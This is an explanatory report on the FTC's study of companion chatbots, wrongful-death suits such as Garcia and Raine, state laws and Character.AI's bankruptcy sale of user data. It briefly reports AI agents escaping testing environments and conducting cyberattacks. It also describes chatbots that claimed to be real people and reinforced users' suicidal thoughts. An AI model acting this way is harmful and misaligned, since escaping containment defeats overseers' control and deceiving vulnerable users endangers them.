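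A chatbot report in 2027 would come roughly 16 to 28 months after the orders. That would be faster than the social media study but slower than the one on AI partnerships, which had a narrower subject. Ferguson told MLex that he did not want to describe an industry that had changed since he launched the study. The order should help because it covers each company's practices up to the day the company finishes answering, whereas the social media companies described only 2019 and 2020.

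In February 2026, Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, the chairman and ranking member of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), asked the FTC to also consider older adults and people with disabilities in its study, and requested a briefing by February 27. They described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who was fatally injured while traveling to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real person and had given him an address. The senators pointed out that the commissioners had named the elderly in their resolution, yet the oldest age group in the order is "25 or older".

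Their criticism is fair, but the order's questions about negative impacts cover users of every age, so a company that knew of a case like Wongbandue's should already have to report it. The FTC will not automatically get a separate figure for people over 65, though it could ask for one fairly easily where companies know their users' ages. A figure for users with disabilities would be harder to get, since a company may have no record of disability, and asking users would mean collecting more sensitive data.

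In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas are part of a separate investigation that the FTC opened that summer. Anthropic is not among the seven companies in the chatbot study. As of early December 2026, the FTC had published no findings from that study.

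## How the study figures in arguments over chatbot liability

By June 2026, families and others had filed at least 20 wrongful death suits against AI companies over their chatbots, MLex reported. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is a product feature, the company's own speech, or third-party content that Section 230 protects, and the outcome of these suits depends partly on that question.

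### Product, speech or someone else's content

Most plaintiffs want the court to treat the chatbot as a product, because product liability makes a company answer for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. In its strict form, a family must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Judges have traditionally refused to apply these rules to the ideas in a book or film, so families try to locate the defect in the software. They can more easily argue that a missing age check is a defect than that a sentence the chatbot wrote is one.

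If a chatbot's output counts as speech, the First Amendment may protect the company even when that output caused harm. The protection has exceptions, such as incitement, but a company that wins with this defense can end a case before it has to hand over internal documents.

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law usually protects Facebook when a user posts something dangerous, but it does not cover content that a service helped to create, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A company might still invoke Section 230 where its chatbot merely repeats a web page, but Character.AI did not rely on the law when asking a court to dismiss the best-known chatbot case.

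### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

Character.AI argued that courts had consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even when speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared Character.AI's characters to computer-controlled figures in video games. They also argued that a ruling for Garcia would violate users' right to receive speech.

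On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product under Florida law for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. On the First Amendment, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that generates a chatbot's text.) But she allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive that text.

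Some accounts made the ruling sound more final than it was. Mealey's, in *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025), reported that the chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". Conway had said only that she was not prepared to call them speech "at this stage", a qualifier that the law professor Eric Goldman stressed on his blog, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. She was deciding whether the case could continue, assuming Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind other judges.

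Free speech advocates thought even this went too far. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the result unfortunate in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The free speech group FIRE complained of "only a cursory analysis" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. They have a point, because it is odd to give users a right to receive speech while doubting that the chatbot's output is speech. Still, calling the output speech would not necessarily have ended the case, because Garcia also objected to the lack of age checks, and letting a child open an account is hard to describe as expression.

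Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case along with several others, and the court dismissed it in October, so no appeals court will resolve this question in that case.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on August 26, 2025. Their suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, makes seven claims. Two allege a defective design and two allege a failure to warn, with one of each under strict liability and the other under negligence. The remaining three are for wrongful death, a claim on behalf of Adam's estate, and a claim under California's unfair competition law.

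In an allegation especially relevant to the FTC's study, the Raines allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, the Raines can argue that a safer design already existed.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. A jury could believe both claims and still find the design defective, but the Raines would have to prove that the defect contributed to his death.

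In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for pretrial management, over their objection. The order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over, but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. The lawyers who asked for coordination cited a "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot harms. They listed the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels.

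In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### What carries over from the social media trials

Many of the lawyers in the ChatGPT cases came from social media litigation, where juries reached their first verdicts on design in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

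The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test trial that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. Because of Section 230, jurors could not hold the companies liable for what other people had posted, so they had to consider features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The verdict shows that a jury can blame a service's design without blaming its content. But a jury's verdict sets no precedent, and this one does not show that social media is a product, since the judge had rejected the strict product liability claims years earlier and left the plaintiffs with negligence.

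Some plaintiffs have done worse. A California appeals court refused in November 2026 to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Teenagers and social media companies preparing for further trials that autumn disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, as Law360 reported in *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence lets a company point to other causes of the harm, and OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's history raises the same difficulty.

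Social media is a good analogy for the business side of chatbots. Both kinds of company can earn more when people stay longer, and both have relied on ages that users type in themselves. Internal warnings also matter in both cases, because an employee's email about a risk is evidence that the company knew about it.

The analogy to social media is weaker for content, because Facebook can say that a stranger wrote a harmful post, but OpenAI cannot say that about ChatGPT's answer. Section 230 therefore protects chatbot companies less, but plaintiffs also have more trouble separating design from content. A lawyer can criticize endless scrolling without mentioning a single post, but would find it much harder to explain what is wrong with an overly agreeable chatbot without quoting it. Once the lawyer quotes it, the company will answer that the family is suing over speech.

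### What the study could add to a case

The FTC's questions about rejected safeguards are probably the most useful to plaintiffs. A company might have tested a feature that ended conversations about self-harm, found that it worked, and dropped it because users spent less time on the app. Under one California test for defective design, jurors weigh a product's risks against its benefits and can consider whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. The company's results and its reason for dropping the feature would help answer both questions. Figures on use by age could show that a company knew how many of its users were teenagers.

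The answers could also support a company's defense against a negligence claim if they include records of careful testing, or research suggesting that the chatbot steered most distressed users toward help.

Plaintiffs do not automatically get the companies' answers to the FTC, since the agency must protect confidential ones. A family can ask the company for a copy of its special report during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side demands evidence from the other. If the company objects that the request is too broad, the judge decides. The family can also demand the underlying emails and test results, so the main advantage of the special report is that someone has already collected the information and sworn to it.

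A published staff report would be easier to obtain, and in civil cases federal courts can admit factual findings from an official investigation. But the report may not name the companies it describes, and it could not establish why a particular teenager died.

The orders have had little visible effect in court so far. The Garcia ruling and the Raine complaint came before them, and no chatbot ruling is known to have relied on them. Lawmakers' clearest use of the orders is a letter from two senators asking the FTC to consider older adults as well.

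### Whether to study first or sue first

Ferguson wants the FTC to understand chatbots before it brings cases over them. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He plans to rely on the existing law of deception, unfairness and false advertising rather than new doctrines for AI. He said the companies' answers would help the agency understand what consumers expect from chatbots, and so judge whether a company's claims are false.

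Ferguson's record fits this approach. Under him, the FTC settled with Workado over allegedly false claims about its detector of AI-written text, and finalized an order against DoNotPay over its "robot lawyer". It also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews. These cases suggest that Ferguson is more willing to police what companies say about AI than to punish them for what others do with it. Chatbot harms don't fit clearly into either category. If a company never promised that its chatbot was safe for teenagers, the FTC might have to prove unfairness instead of deception.

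A badly chosen first case could produce a ruling that makes later ones harder to win, which is a good argument for caution. But California generally gives families two years to file a wrongful death suit, and the FTC's report may take about that long, so families who wait for it risk missing the deadline.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors to take breaks, and must try to keep sexually explicit material from them. People injured by a violation can sue for damages, with less need to argue over whether a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to show that the company broke one of the law's specific rules. By June 2026, at least seven states had enacted restrictions on how chatbots deal with minors.

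Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman the same month. Ferguson said he had "respect for that", though he would not have started there. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The states shared lawyers and used long identical passages, and many of their accusations resembled claims that Meta had settled with state attorneys general in August. The social media cases have given the states a model for their chatbot suits, though a settlement does not test whether the legal theory is right.

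The FTC's separate investigation of AI companies appears to cover more than the chatbot study does. By the time the agency confirmed the investigation in September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped testing environments and conducted cyberattacks, according to CBS News. The October subpoenas reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Readers cannot learn what the FTC has found in the chatbot study from news about this investigation.

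### Bills to keep minors away, and ITIF's objection

In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill that would keep children and teenagers off companion chatbots. Its supporters fear that chatbots are fueling a mental health crisis, though committee members acknowledged that passing the bill into law would be difficult.

ITIF, the think tank that had rejected the FTC's social media report, opposes this approach. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other harms show a need for regulation, but argues that legislators are copying ineffective social media rules. These rules, such as age checks for everyone and outright bans, would cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults. Ambrose instead proposes a "child flag" that parents would use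 to mark a device as belonging to a child. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. Ambrose also favors parental controls and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

The flag would collect less personal data than an ID check, but it would be optional, so it would not protect a teenager whose parents had not set it or who used a friend's phone. Parental controls have a similar weakness, and the companies' answers to the FTC about default settings and opt-outs may show how much these controls protect children in practice.

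A ban might prevent the worst conversations, but it would also stop the harmless ones, and legislators do not yet know how common each kind is. Ambrose's recommendations include funding more research, so Ferguson's study could help ITIF's side as well as supporters of a ban.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI had already tried something close to a ban in 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026). It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable, and investors' worries about litigation (KQED, *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*, 2026). He told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating it. The company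 was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits were probably only part of its trouble.

A bankruptcy filing generally halts private lawsuits against a company and forces people with unpaid claims to compete with its other creditors. A family with a strong case against a bankrupt chatbot maker may still collect little.

In November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for its app and chat histories. The bid was $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure before approving the bid, and Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

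The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists and doctors. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the data.

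The coalition wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. According to Jones, it also asked the court to exclude models trained on such data. It cited cases in which the FTC had made companies destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its Kurbo program had to destroy models built with data from children under 13. Kentucky has separately accused Character.AI of using minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model without proper consent.

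Character.AI announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash portion is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a $20 million license to some of Character.AI's technology, which excludes the app and the chats. Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, saying the data would move with the platform so people could keep using their accounts.

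The company also said the buyer would not get the accounts of users under 18 or their associated data. This meets one of the states' main demands but leaves gaps. A child who claimed to be an adult may not count as under 18 in the company's records, and a 19-year-old's account may contain chats from the age of 15. The states had specifically objected to selling chats that users created as minors. The buyer would also get the AI models, regardless of what data the company used to train them. As of December 5, the court had not approved either deal but had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. Character.AI expected to complete both sales around the end of the month.
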